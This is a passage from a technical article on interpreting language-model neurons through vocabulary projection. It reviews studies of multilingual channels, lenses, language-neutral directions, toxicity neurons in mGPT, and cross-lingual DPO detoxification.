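4. Repeat with a new random h, 50 times per vector.

The masking is essential. Without it, 20 runs on the same vector kept finding nearly the same channel, and the channels they found together accounted for 19% of the vector's length on average. With masking, the figure was 78%.

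To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one from its top tokens and some texts that activate it. A language model then wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that did not. They counted a channel as faithful if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the fitting sentences. As baselines, they used the autoencoder directions that align best with the same neuron, with either published descriptions or new ones written the same way as ROTATE's.

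| Share of faithful channels | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder, published descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Autoencoder, new descriptions | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

These scores come from the gate's key vectors, so they concern what makes a neuron fire. Avrahamy and colleagues used ablation to test output directions. They enlarged an output direction, substituted it for a word in a prompt that leads the model to repeat its input, and recorded the words the model produced. Removing one channel from the direction beforehand made that channel's tokens 87–90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them 14–24% more frequent on average, with very wide variation between cases. The channels are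 therefore largely separable. However, the test shows how an enlarged vector affects the model's output when placed at its input, and a neuron in normal use writes a much smaller vector at a later layer.

For 20 gate vectors in Gemma 2 2B, the ROTATE paper looked up each channel's top 50 tokens in the neuron's original token list. It found that 97.1% were outside the original top 200, with a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000. The paper takes this as evidence that ROTATE finds content that the plain projection never reaches, but randomly chosen tokens would also have a median rank near the middle. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, rotating a random vector ten degrees toward a token's vector is typically enough to rank that token first. Some of a channel's tokens could therefore come from the rotation rather than the neuron. Repeated runs from different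 random starts do find similar channels, but the behavioral test addresses this concern best, and more than half of Gemma's channels failed it.

At least one published channel mixes languages. An output channel of neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B contains English "until" and "Till", Spanish "hasta", and "jusqu", the start of French "jusqu'à". The neuron promotes these words when its coefficient is negative, as on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". Another channel of the same neuron contains "wasn't", "weren't" and "didn't", with no counterparts from other languages among the tokens shown. In Llama 3.1 8B, the description of what activates one neuron in layer 18 includes "Slavic language fragments".

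The "until" channel covers three European languages in one script, and Avrahamy and colleagues chose the neuron as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how common such channels are. It is still somewhat better evidence of a shared meaning than an ordinary token list, because favoring high kurtosis makes ROTATE less likely to find channels that mix languages. If the two groups of ten tokens in the example were English and Spanish words for the same thing, a channel for either language alone would still have higher kurtosis than one combining both. ROTATE may therefore split a meaning that the neuron shares between languages, so a set of single-language channels would not prove that the original direction was only a combination of separate words.

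### Effects that pass through later layers

A direction can also have an effect that no projection onto the vocabulary would show. Suppose the residual stream of the four-word model has a fourth number, which is zero in every token's vector. A neuron with the output direction (0, 0, 0, 1) then gives "not", "não", "dog" and "cão" a score of zero each, so its token list is blank. Suppose also that a later ReLU neuron has the key vector (0, 0, 0, 1) and the output direction (1, 0, 0, 0). When the first neuron adds its direction once, the second fires with a coefficient of 1 and raises the scores of "not" and "não" by 2 each. The first neuron therefore promotes negation in both languages through the second.

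Lee and colleagues give the general form. For small changes, a later layer passes on whatever an earlier one wrote and adds its own response, which a matrix J approximates. With two later layers, an output direction v reaches the end of the model as:

(I + J₂)(I + J₁)v = v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v

The plain projection keeps only the first term, the direct effect. The alternative, Query Lens, also includes the other terms. Its drawback is that J depends on the input text, so the token list is no longer a fixed property of the weights.

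To test which list is more accurate, they forced autoencoder directions to fire on 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and recorded the 25 tokens whose rank rose most. The plain projection's top 25 contained between 6% and 13% of these tokens, depending on the model. Query Lens's top 25 contained between 9% and 15%, or only two to four tokens, and its advantage was larger in earlier layers. The test may be too strict, since a common word that already ranks near the top can't rise far. The four models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Still, the results suggest that a token list shouldn't be treated as a prediction of what the model will write.

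Anthropic's Jacobian lens averages over 1,000 texts instead of depending on a single one, which gives one matrix per layer. It also counts effects on later words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares how well different lenses recover a concept that the model must work out but doesn't write. The Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens on all six sets of prompts, and by a wide margin on the multilingual set.

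*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports the opposite result on much smaller models, with the Jacobian lens doing worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The results may not conflict, because the logit lens is unusually reliable on GPT-2 and Anthropic itself found the Jacobian lens worse at predicting the next token. For now, the choice of lens depends on the model and on what the researcher wants to find. Both studies tested the lenses on the residual stream, so neither shows how well the Jacobian lens works on a neuron's output direction.

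### Words that the vocabulary holds only in pieces

All of these methods score single tokens, so none can list a word that the tokenizer splits. This limit affects even English words. When a Claude model represents blackmail in one test, the Jacobian lens shows "black" and "ext", and when the model represents photosynthesis, the lens shows "phot". An English speaker can guess the rest from the context, but a reader can't guess a Telugu word from its first byte.

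A model generates one token at a time, so just before a three-token word, a neuron can help produce the word only by raising the score of its first token. A direction that promoted the word for "until" in every language would therefore raise one whole token for English and one fragment for each language that splits the word. Those fragments also begin many other words, so training is less likely to link them strongly to this meaning.

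Words from different languages share a limited number of places on the token list. In the Llama sample, spellings of "for" take all five places on neuron 15's list. If each language took five places, six languages would fill a list of 30, and a seventh language's word could be missing despite a high score.

Anthropic's study also tests a partial remedy, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that end just before the word. The researchers averaged the residual stream at that point over the passages and corrected for what the words have in common. This gives one vector for each whole word, and with these vectors "blackmail" appears directly. The method doesn't depend on how many tokens a word has, so researchers could make vectors for Telugu words and compare output directions with them. They would need a model that writes Telugu well enough to predict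 the right word.

### What a list can support

Suppose the token list for a neuron in a late layer begins with "not", "nicht" and "не", all scoring far above the rest. The list supports the claim that this neuron, when its coefficient is positive, directly raises these three tokens relative to most of the vocabulary. It doesn't show how large the effect is or what later layers do with the same vector. Zhang and colleagues similarly advise treating any projection as an approximation of what the final layer could read from a vector. If the neuron is in an early layer, or the scores are nearly flat, even this direct effect may have little to do with the neuron's role in the model.

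If Telugu is missing from the list, the next step is to compare the score of the first token of the Telugu word for "not" with the scores of the first tokens of unrelated Telugu words. A clearly higher score would be evidence that the direction includes Telugu, even if the token ranks only 5,000th. A similar score would be evidence against this only if the token is distinctive enough to identify the word. To call the neuron a negation neuron, researchers also need to know which texts activate it, whether those activations are positive or negative, and how the model's output changes when they switch the neuron off.

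## What would make a direction language-independent

A token list that begins with "not", "nicht" and "не" is consistent with several interpretations of the neuron's output direction. The table lists five possible interpretations, using negation as the example, and what each predicts. A direction counts as language-independent only if it encodes a meaning without favoring any language.

| The direction is | Promoted tokens | When the neuron fires | Effect of ablation |
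|---|---|---|---|
| A word list in one language | "not", "never", "nor" | Mostly on English text | Negation gets worse in English only |
| A list of translations | "not", "nicht", "не", with gaps and uneven scores | On text in the listed languages | Negation gets worse in the listed languages only |
| A meaning with a lean | Words for "not" in every language, the English one highest | On text in every language | Negation gets worse everywhere, most of all in English |
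| A meaning with no lean | Words for "not" in every language, at equal scores | On text in every language | Negation gets equally worse everywhere |
| A choice of language | Unrelated English words | Whenever the model is about to write English, on any topic | The model writes the right meaning in the wrong language |

The predictions about firing are the least reliable, because a neuron's key vectors determine when it fires, and they need not match its output direction. A neuron could fire only on Italian text and still promote the words for "not" equally in every language. Ablation can also mislead, because if other neurons promote the same words, switching one off will change little, whichever of the five accounts is correct.

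At least some parts of language models separate meaning from choice of language. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The study gave models five example translations followed by a new sentence, then spoiled the examples in one of two ways. The translations were either correct but in a mixture of other languages, or unrelated sentences in the right language. The study then restored one head's usual output at a time and measured how much more likely the correct next token became. In Gemma 3 12B, the heads that helped with the language were mostly different from those that helped with the meaning. Switching off the language heads left the models unable to translate into the correct language, as the table predicts for a choice of language.

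*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) describes a less clean separation between language and meaning in the residual stream. Overwriting 400 of its 4,096 entries at a single layer could switch Llama 2 7B's output to another language while keeping much of the content. But overwriting more entries made the switch more reliable and the translation worse, which suggests some of these entries carry meaning as well as language.

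### Splitting a token's vector into parts

To say exactly what "no lean" means, we can write the unembedding vector of the word for meaning c in language ℓ as a sum:

e(c, ℓ) = μ(c) + λ(ℓ) + r(c, ℓ)

The meaning part μ(c) is the same for every word with meaning c, and the language part λ(ℓ) is the same for every word in language ℓ. The remainder r(c, ℓ) is what is left after subtracting both. Averaging can split any set of vectors this way, so the split is informative only if the remainder is fairly small.

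*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) measured the three parts for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages, using Meta's translation model NLLB-200. For words given without a sentence, meaning accounted for 44.7% of the variation and language for 25.7%, leaving about 30% for the remainder. These vectors come from the part of the model that processes the source text, so the proportions may be different in a language model's unembedding matrix.

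Now take the words for one meaning in two languages, A and B. An output direction v gives them static scores that differ by:

v · e(c, A) − v · e(c, B) = v · (λ(A) − λ(B)) + v · (r(c, A) − r(c, B))

The meaning part cancels. The neuron leaves the odds between the two words unchanged only if this difference is zero. If the remainders are negligible, this means v · (λ(A) − λ(B)) = 0, so v must be orthogonal to the difference between the two language parts. It doesn't have to be orthogonal to each language part separately, because if v has the same dot product with all of them, that dot product adds the same amount to every token's score, which doesn't change the softmax output.

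Orthogonality makes a direction neutral but doesn't guarantee that it has meaning. To represent negation, for example, a direction must also have a larger dot product with the meaning part for "not" than with those for other words.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) prove a general version of this condition for any two properties that vary independently, such as gender and language in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They also tested 46 English–French translation pairs, such as "April" and "avril", in Llama 2 7B. The differences within these pairs lined up approximately with a common direction, and did so much better than the differences between random pairs of words. Some of the noise comes from tokens with two uses, such as "est", which is French for "east" and also the beginning of "estuary".

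*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) offers an explanation for this regularity. It proves that, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, ordinary training pushes the differences for one property toward a common direction. The proof assumes that each token has exactly one value for every property, which does not hold for a token shared by English and French.

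A dot product near zero is weak evidence of neutrality, however, because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost orthogonal anyway. In n dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically around 1/√n, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B. The LessWrong post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* raises this objection to the work of Park and colleagues, whose geometry makes even nonsense categories and untrained token vectors look orthogonal. Almost any neuron would pass a test for neutrality that only required a small overlap with the language difference, so the overlap has to be small compared with the neuron's effect on meaning.

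### Three directions compared

Each word vector in the toy vocabulary of "not", "não", "dog" and "cão" is exactly the sum of a meaning part and a language part. The meaning part is (2, 0, 0) for negation and (0, 0, 2) for dogs. The language part is (0, 1, 0) for English and (0, −1, 0) for Portuguese. The language gap in the table is the score of "not" minus the score of "não", and the meaning gap is the score of "not" minus the score of "dog".

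| Output direction | not | não | dog | cão | Language gap | Meaning gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The direction (1, 0, 0) makes "not" more likely relative to "dog" and doesn't change the odds between "not" and "não", so it encodes a meaning without favoring either language. The direction (0, 1, 0) makes "not" more likely relative to "não" and doesn't change the odds between "not" and "dog", so it encodes only a choice of language. The direction (1, 1, 0) makes "not" more likely relative to both words, as would a direction that encodes a meaning but also favors English words.

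In the full list for (1, 1, 0), "não" and "dog" are tied, which makes the Portuguese word look accidental. Ranking each language's tokens separately makes it clearer that the direction promotes negation in both languages, since "não" scores 2 higher than "cão", just as "not" scores 2 higher than "dog". For (0, 1, 0), the two words of each language are tied. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses a similar test, called cross-readout, on a model's hidden states. It takes the state produced by a question in one language and checks whether the right answer ranks first among the other language's answer tokens.

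With this vocabulary, a neuron can't represent a word list in one language, such as one that raises only "not". For every output direction, the scores of "not" and "cão" add up to the same total as the scores of "não" and "dog", so if "não", "dog" and "cão" all have the same score, "not" must have it too. A neuron could raise "not" alone only if the vector for "not" had a remainder, a component that neither "não" nor "dog" has.

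A list of translations is a sum of such remainders, while a shared meaning lies along μ(c). If the list were complete and all its words had equal scores, the list and the shared meaning would have the same direct effect on the next token. Researchers could distinguish them by estimating μ(c) from every language except Portuguese and keeping only the component of v that lies along it. If that component still raises "não" above other Portuguese words, v contains a meaning that the languages share. Otherwise, the original score of "não" came from a part specific to that word.

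Remainders can also make a seemingly neutral direction lean toward one language. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) sketch a three-dimensional picture much like this one, with an axis for concepts, an axis for language and a spare one. English tokens have a stronger concept component there than Chinese ones. If "not" were (2.5, 1, 0) and "não" were (1.5, −1, 0), the direction (1, 0, 0) would give them scores of 2.5 and 1.5, even though it has no component along the language axis.

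### The argument that the vocabulary does the work

A skeptic could argue that a neuron's list being full of translations reveals nothing about the neuron. If the unembedding vectors for "not", "nicht" and "не" already point in similar directions, any output direction close to the vector for "not" will also promote the other two. Training might have fitted the neuron to one English word, and the multilingual list would then reflect the unembedding matrix.

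In the toy vocabulary, if a neuron's output direction is a copy of the vector for "not", (2, 1, 0), the scores are 5 for "not", 3 for "não", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "cão". The Portuguese translation ranks second even though the direction is a copy of an English word's vector.

How far the premise holds depends on the model. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (Wen-Yi and Mimno, 2023) compares the nearest neighbors of tokens in the input embeddings of two multilingual models, Google's mT5 and Meta's XLM-R. In mT5, the neighbors of "Comment" include German "Kommentar", French "Commentaire" and Bulgarian "Коментар". In XLM-R, they are English words such as "Review", "Blog" and "Update". A token's 50 nearest neighbors cover an average of 7.61 writing systems and other character types in mT5, compared with 1.64 in XLM-R. Neither model's training included an explicit collection of translated texts, and Wen-Yi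 and Mimno can't explain why the two differ. Their result shows that input embeddings can place words with similar meanings in different languages close together, but it doesn't establish that a given model's unembedding matrix does the same.

*Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that the word in another language with the most similar vector is often not the translation, especially when the languages are very different. The skeptic's argument is therefore stronger for a list with "not" and "nicht" than for one that also includes the correct Chinese, Arabic and Telugu words.

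As a control, researchers can take the neuron's top token, multiply its unembedding vector by the unembedding matrix, and keep the same number of top-scoring tokens as they kept for the neuron. For the Washington neuron in Qwen, this would give the neighbors of "Washington". If these include 华盛顿 and as many other translations as the neuron's list does, the similarity between the tokens' unembedding vectors is enough to explain the list. The neuron might be closer to a lower-ranked token, so researchers should repeat the comparison for the other top tokens.

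Counting translations ignores their scores, but the ratio of the language gap to the meaning gap takes them into account. For the vector of "not", the language gap is 2 and the meaning gap is 4, so the ratio is one half. The ratio is 0 for (1, 0, 0), which is more even between the languages than the vector of "not". It is 1 for (1, 1, 0), so this direction favors English more strongly than the vector of "not" does, even though "não" is tied for second place.

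The control has a weakness that follows from a point Park and colleagues make about similarity between tokens. Suppose we double the second number in every token's vector and halve it in the residual stream and in every output direction. All scores and predictions stay the same. The direction (1, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0.5, 0) and still gives 3, 1, 1 and −1. But the vector for "not" is now (2, 2, 0), which scores "dog" at 4 and "não" at 0, so "não" is no longer its nearest neighbor. Unlike a neuron's scores, which measure its direct effect, a token's neighbors depend partly on how training happened to scale the space. Jiang and colleagues argue that training makes the ordinary scale somewhat meaningful, so the control is still worth running, but a narrow pass or failure is weak evidence.

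Even if the skeptic is completely right, a neuron that copies the vector for "not" still raises "não" above "dog" and "cão". But the model would store the link between the languages in the unembedding matrix, not in the feed-forward layer.

### Language directions in six models

A direction that chooses a language should be easy to recognize because its list should be full of that language's words. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, tested a related expectation in six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. At every layer they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses one learned vector per language to identify whether a sentence is in English, Spanish, French, German or Chinese. The probes worked well from the first block onward, with average accuracy between 85.5% for GPT-OSS-20B and 96.2% for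 Llama 3.1 8B.

Kim and Lee then compared the probe's language vectors with the unembedding vector of every token, and assigned each token to the closest language. For each language, they took the layer where it was assigned the most tokens and measured what share of those tokens belonged to it. The average over the five languages was about 15% in every model. English had the highest share, at 53–70%. Chinese averaged 16.4% in the three Qwen-based models, which were trained on more Chinese, and 3.9% in the two models trained mostly on English. Spanish, French and German never exceeded 2%.

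The figures for the European languages are too low, because Kim and Lee identified a token's language by its script and accents. Spanish "perro" and German "Hund" have no accents, so they count as misses.

Kim and Lee attribute the fourfold difference for Chinese to the training data, but it may only reflect the vocabularies. If tokens were distributed among the five languages at random, the match rate for Chinese would equal the share of Chinese tokens in the vocabulary. Results from the three Qwen-based models fit this explanation, since the share of the vocabulary assigned to Chinese varies from 23% to 67% but the match rate stays between 15.7% and 17.7%. A vector that picked out Chinese tokens should have a higher match rate when it selects fewer of them.

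The low match rates show that a vector can identify the language of a text without pointing toward that language's words. A neuron could pass a language signal to later layers along such a vector even if its list mixes languages, so a mixed list doesn't prove that the neuron is language-neutral. Starting from the vocabulary works better. Park and colleagues averaged the differences between French words and their Spanish translations in Llama 2 7B, and the resulting direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text.

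### Language entropy

Studies that cover thousands of neurons need a number for how mixed a list is. One option is language entropy. Label each of the top tokens with a language, let p(ℓ) be the share of tokens in language ℓ, and compute:

H = −Σ p(ℓ) log₂ p(ℓ)

A list in one language has an entropy of 0 bits. Two equally common languages give 1 bit, and five give log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. A list of 30 tokens with 24 in English and six in Chinese gives 0.72 bits.

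Some studies apply the same formula to a neuron's firing. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* describes an earlier method that classifies neurons as language-specific when their firing has low entropy across input languages. The two versions can give different results. For example, a neuron that promotes only English words but fires equally on text in five languages has a token entropy of 0 bits and a firing entropy of 2.32 bits.

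Token entropy depends only on the language labels, so it doesn't measure whether the words share a meaning. English "dog", French "maison" (house), German "Krieg" (war), Russian "но" (but) and Chinese 的 (a grammatical particle) have the maximum entropy for five tokens, 2.32 bits. The measure also doesn't account for the tokens' scores. The top three tokens for (1, 1, 0) are "not", "não" and "dog", which gives 0.92 bits. The top two for (1, 0, 0) give 1 bit, so entropy hardly separates a direction that leans toward English from a neutral one.

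Names often make entropy misleadingly high. The neighbors of "Nike" in mT5 include the Japanese, Arabic and Korean spellings, which copy the sound of the name. Even in XLM-R, where neighbors otherwise tend to stay in one language, the neighbors of アメリカ (Japanese for "America") include the Korean and Chinese words for the United States. The Washington neuron's list has the same problem, since the Chinese entry 华盛顿 copies the sound of "Washington". The entry 京 ("capital") is better evidence of a shared meaning, because it resembles "Washington" in neither sound nor spelling.

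Punctuation and numerals can also raise the entropy. A neuron that promotes the Chinese, Arabic and Hindi marks for the end of a sentence has top tokens from three writing systems, but it may encode only that a sentence is over. Counting such marks as a separate category, or leaving them out, avoids this problem.

Cognates and loanwords make even the language labels unreliable. "Radio" is a word in English, Spanish, Italian and German, so splitting it equally among the four gives a single token an entropy of 2 bits. Short tokens cause the same problem. For example, "war" is an English noun and a German verb. Wendler and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing words whose translations don't begin with the same token as the English word.

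Mathewson's results suggest that this precaution matters more for some words than for others. Modern loanwords such as "coffee", "radio" and "internet" had very similar vectors across languages in NLLB-200, with an average similarity of 0.89, but their spellings also overlapped twice as much as those of the basic words. Among the basic words, spelling similarity explained only about 1% of the variation in how closely the translations' vectors matched across 92 Latin-alphabet languages. A list of differently spelled translations of an everyday word is therefore much better evidence of a shared meaning than an equally multilingual list for "radio".

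## Directions that promote one meaning in several languages

Some of the clearest lists of differently spelled translations come from research on toxic text. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) asked why training a multilingual model on English examples alone also makes it less toxic in other languages. They proposed that the neurons that produce toxic text promote words in many languages. They tested this explanation on mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 196,608 neurons spread evenly across 24 layers.

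### From a toxicity probe to 36 neurons

They found the neurons in four steps:

1. They trained a linear probe, here a single vector, to recognize toxic English internet comments from the average final-layer residual stream.
2. They ranked all 196,608 output directions by cosine similarity to the probe and kept the closest 100.
3. They gave mGPT English prompts that tend to lead to toxic text and averaged each neuron's coefficient over the next 20 tokens. For 36 of the 100 neurons, the average was above zero.
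4. They listed the top 30 promoted tokens for each of those 36 output directions.

The probe classified 94.3% of held-out comments correctly, but about 90% of the comments were harmless, so a probe that labeled every comment harmless would have scored about 90%. The probe measures toxicity only roughly, and some of the neurons it selected have little to do with toxicity.

### What the 36 lists contain

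Five of the lists are mainly about sex, and several of those contain pornographic terms. One of the five, from neuron 7176 in layer 13, contains mostly ordinary words for women and femininity in ten European languages. Its Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian words for "feminine" are cognates, so they are weak evidence of a shared meaning. Its words for "women" are much better evidence, because most of them look very different from each other. The table shows these words along with groups from five other lists.

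| Neuron | Shared meaning | Promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13, 7176 | women | women, femmes (French), vrouwen (Dutch), kvinnor (Swedish), женщин (Russian) |
| Layer 8, 7612 | as a result of | akibat (Indonesian), infolge (German), עקב (Hebrew) |
| Layer 18, 486 | seize | захват (Russian), 奪 (Chinese and Japanese), chiếm (Vietnamese), przeję (Polish) |
| Layer 14, 7052 | violation | violation, наруш (Russian), 違反 (Chinese and Japanese) |
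| Layer 12, 3431 | born | born, geboren (German), født (Danish and Norwegian) |
| Layer 13, 2337 | propaganda | propaganda, пропаг (Russian) |

The last row comes from a list about corruption and deceit that Li and colleagues give in the main text of their paper as an example of a multilingual direction. It is one of the weaker examples, because most of its tokens are English words or Latin roots such as "corrup", "manipul" and "fraud", and the two Russian entries are the beginnings of loanwords. Another example in the main text, a list about political controversy from layer 3, consists mostly of English words such as "criticism", "accusations", "allegations" and "politician". Its Chinese entries mean "crime", "ethnic group" and "support", and none of them translates an English word on the list.

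Li and colleagues assigned a toxic theme to 20 of the 36 lists and marked the other 16 as having none. Many of the 16 are collections of word endings or capital letters. But they also include the list with "born", "geboren" and "født", which has "married" in English, German and Spanish too. This neuron seems to promote words used in biographies. By a rough count, ten of the 36 lists have words for the same thing in at least three languages.

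Even the good lists usually cover more than one meaning. Neuron 486 promotes words for seizing, selling, owning and burning. Besides its words for "as a result of", neuron 7612 promotes "threat" in Italian, French and Spanish, and Chinese and Vietnamese words for "serious" or "heavy". These directions resemble the English topics that Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2, but they span several languages. A direction for a topic can still be language-independent, but it doesn't show that the model has one direction per meaning.

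Two of the sexual lists come from layers 1 and 3, and both include English, Spanish, Russian and Arabic words. Readable lists are surprising in such early layers, where vocabulary projection often fails. They also suggest that at least some links between languages don't depend on many layers of processing. Li and colleagues did not compare the lists with the neighbors of each neuron's top token, so those links might come from the unembedding matrix itself.

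### Raising and lowering the coefficients

Li and colleagues next tested whether the lists predict what mGPT writes. They added 5 to the coefficient of each of the four neurons most related to sex while mGPT continued the words "I want to" in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. Before the change, the French continuation was about being a good man. Afterwards, all four continuations were sexually explicit, and each stayed in the language of its prompt.

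We would expect this result from a direction that has a meaning but no strong bias toward any language, like (1, 0, 0) in the four-word model. If the four neurons had mainly promoted English words, a large push should have switched the French and Chinese continuations to English. But four short examples can't rule out a mild bias, and Li and colleagues did not compare the scores of translations within a list.

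They also lowered the coefficients of all 36 neurons by a fixed amount and measured toxicity on prompts in 17 languages. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Lowering the coefficients is a stronger intervention than ablation, which sets them to zero, because subtracting enough makes them negative.

The experiment has no control with randomly chosen neurons. Pushing any 36 neurons far enough might damage the text, and damaged text may also score as less toxic. Random neurons probably wouldn't account for most of the drop, since raising ten directions with harmless lists in Geva and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment reduced toxicity only slightly. But that experiment used a different model and a different kind of change, and it would have been easy to repeat the mGPT experiment with 36 random neurons.

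Li and colleagues report that the input side of these neurons is multilingual too. They had selected the 36 neurons for firing on English prompts, but the neurons also had positive average coefficients on toxic prompts in many of the other languages. They use the term "dual multilinguality" for neurons whose key vectors respond to several languages and whose output directions promote words in several languages. The key-vector result is harder to interpret because the comparison includes only toxic prompts, so a neuron that fires on nearly any text would produce the same pattern.

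### Whether these neurons explain the transfer between languages

Li and colleagues trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model's weights to make the preferred continuation in each pair more likely and the other less likely. They used 24,576 pairs, all in English. Before training, mGPT produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 46.8% of prompts, averaged over the 17 languages. After training, it did so for 3.9%. Larger models improved less. Llama 3 8B went from 64.2% to 20.1%, and Aya-23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, went from 56.8% to 23.2%. For these two models, training adjusted under 2% as many parameters as full training would have.

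In mGPT, the average coefficients of the 36 neurons fell in all 17 languages after the English training. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect transfers from English to other languages because the training suppresses these shared neurons.

Later work on newer models suggests that suppressing such neurons explains only part of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) selected the 256 neurons in each of four models whose output directions were closest to a toxicity probe. They then took each model before DPO and set only those neurons' coefficients to their average values after DPO. This achieved 23.9% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. Most of DPO's reduction came from small changes spread over a very large number of neurons.

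This doesn't contradict the result of the mGPT intervention, since strongly changing the activations of a few neurons can alter what a model writes even if training works mostly by other means. However, the success of English-only training is weak evidence for multilingual output directions, because the training may rely mostly on neurons whose lists of promoted tokens no one has examined.

Yang and colleagues also print some of the promoted tokens, and these look much less multilingual than mGPT's. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron promotes "waste", "trash", "garbage", "junk" and "wastes", and the toxic tokens they list for Gemma and Mistral are also English. They print only five or six tokens per neuron, so translations could appear further down the rankings. But the first five tokens for mGPT's neuron 7176 include Spanish, Russian and German. The difference may reflect the training data, since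 mGPT is a multilingual model and the others learned mainly from English.

The effect tended to be larger in languages that mGPT represents more like English, which Li and colleagues offer as further evidence that it spreads through shared representations. They measured this similarity with sentence retrieval, checking how often the English vector closest to the model's internal vector for a sentence in another language was that of its translation. They used 200 toxic prompts in parallel translation and averaged the accuracy over all layers. Across languages, accuracy correlated with the percentage drop in toxicity at r = 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 in the smaller of two BLOOM models, 0.66 in the larger one and 0.78 in Llama 2 7B. Romance and Germanic languages ranked highest on both measures in mGPT, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest drops in toxicity.

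Those four languages also had the least training text, which could explain both results without any role for shared toxicity neurons. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) compared the two explanations using the same English training pairs on newer models. English DPO again reduced toxicity in other languages. But languages whose sentence vectors were more similar to English showed larger reductions only in Gemma 2 9B and its base version, and in Aya Expanse they showed smaller ones. The amount of web text in a language was a better predictor, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.6 in absolute value for every model except the Aya ones. The replication isn't exact, because they measured average similarity instead of retrieval accuracy.

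After English DPO, Llama 3.1 more often answered in the wrong language, a side effect that the shared-neuron account doesn't predict. In one example, its reply to a German prompt changed from toxic German to nontoxic text in another language. Suppressing a direction that encodes only toxicity shouldn't affect the choice of language, so the training must also have changed something else in Llama 3.1. The two Aya models became less toxic without this side effect.

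The transfer also depends on the training method. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) trained Aya Expanse 8B and BLOOM 7B to imitate harmless English text and found that the improvement carried over poorly to Chinese and Hindi. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that this kind of training increased toxicity in their models. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that safety training transfers unreliably between languages. The behavior of trained models is therefore weak evidence about individual output directions, and the best evidence from mGPT remains the lists and the direct changes to the coefficients.

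### Words for "not" in two reasoning models

Negation gives a cleaner test than toxicity because it is a single meaning with short, common words in every language. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found multilingual negation neurons while studying how a reasoning model recognizes that it has found the right answer. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on a number puzzle called Countdown, in which the model has to combine three or four numbers, such as 20, 14 and 40, to reach a target, such as 28. After training, the model marked each successful attempt with "this works" and each failed attempt with "not" followed by the target.

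The fixed format let Lee and colleagues train probes at the point where the model is about to write "this" or "not". Each probe has one vector for success and one for failure. In each of the model's 36 layers, they took the 50 output directions closest to each vector, for a total of 3,600 of the model's 396,288 directions (0.9%).

In this model, the ten highest-scoring tokens for neuron 5650 in layer 32 are Portuguese "não", German "nicht", Vietnamese "không", Russian "не" and six Chinese tokens that begin with 不, the usual word for "not". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger general-purpose reasoning model, has a similar neuron, 12793 in layer 44. Lee and colleagues print seven tokens for it: "não", 不, "nicht", Indonesian "tidak", "не", "ikke" (Danish and Norwegian) and Dutch "niet". These words come from several language families and are written in three scripts, and apart from "nicht"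 and "niet" they hardly resemble one another.

Neither list contains the English word "not", which rules out the simplest version of the skeptic's argument, that the neuron is a copy of that word's vector. The neuron could still be a near copy of another word's vector, such as the one for "não".

The missing English word also suggests that these directions favor some languages over others. In the four-word model, the direction (1, −1, 0) gives "não" a score of 3 and "not" a score of 1, the same as "cão", so it encodes negation but favors Portuguese over English. Other neurons in the Qwen model favor English. Neuron 10127 in layer 31 promotes "not" most, followed by "không", "nicht" and several Chinese forms, with "не" and "não" further down. If two neurons with opposite preferences fire together, the preferences can cancel. For example, (1, −1, 0) plus (1, 1, 0) is (2, 0, 0), which favors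 neither language. A model could therefore represent negation without favoring a language even if each of its negation neurons favored one.

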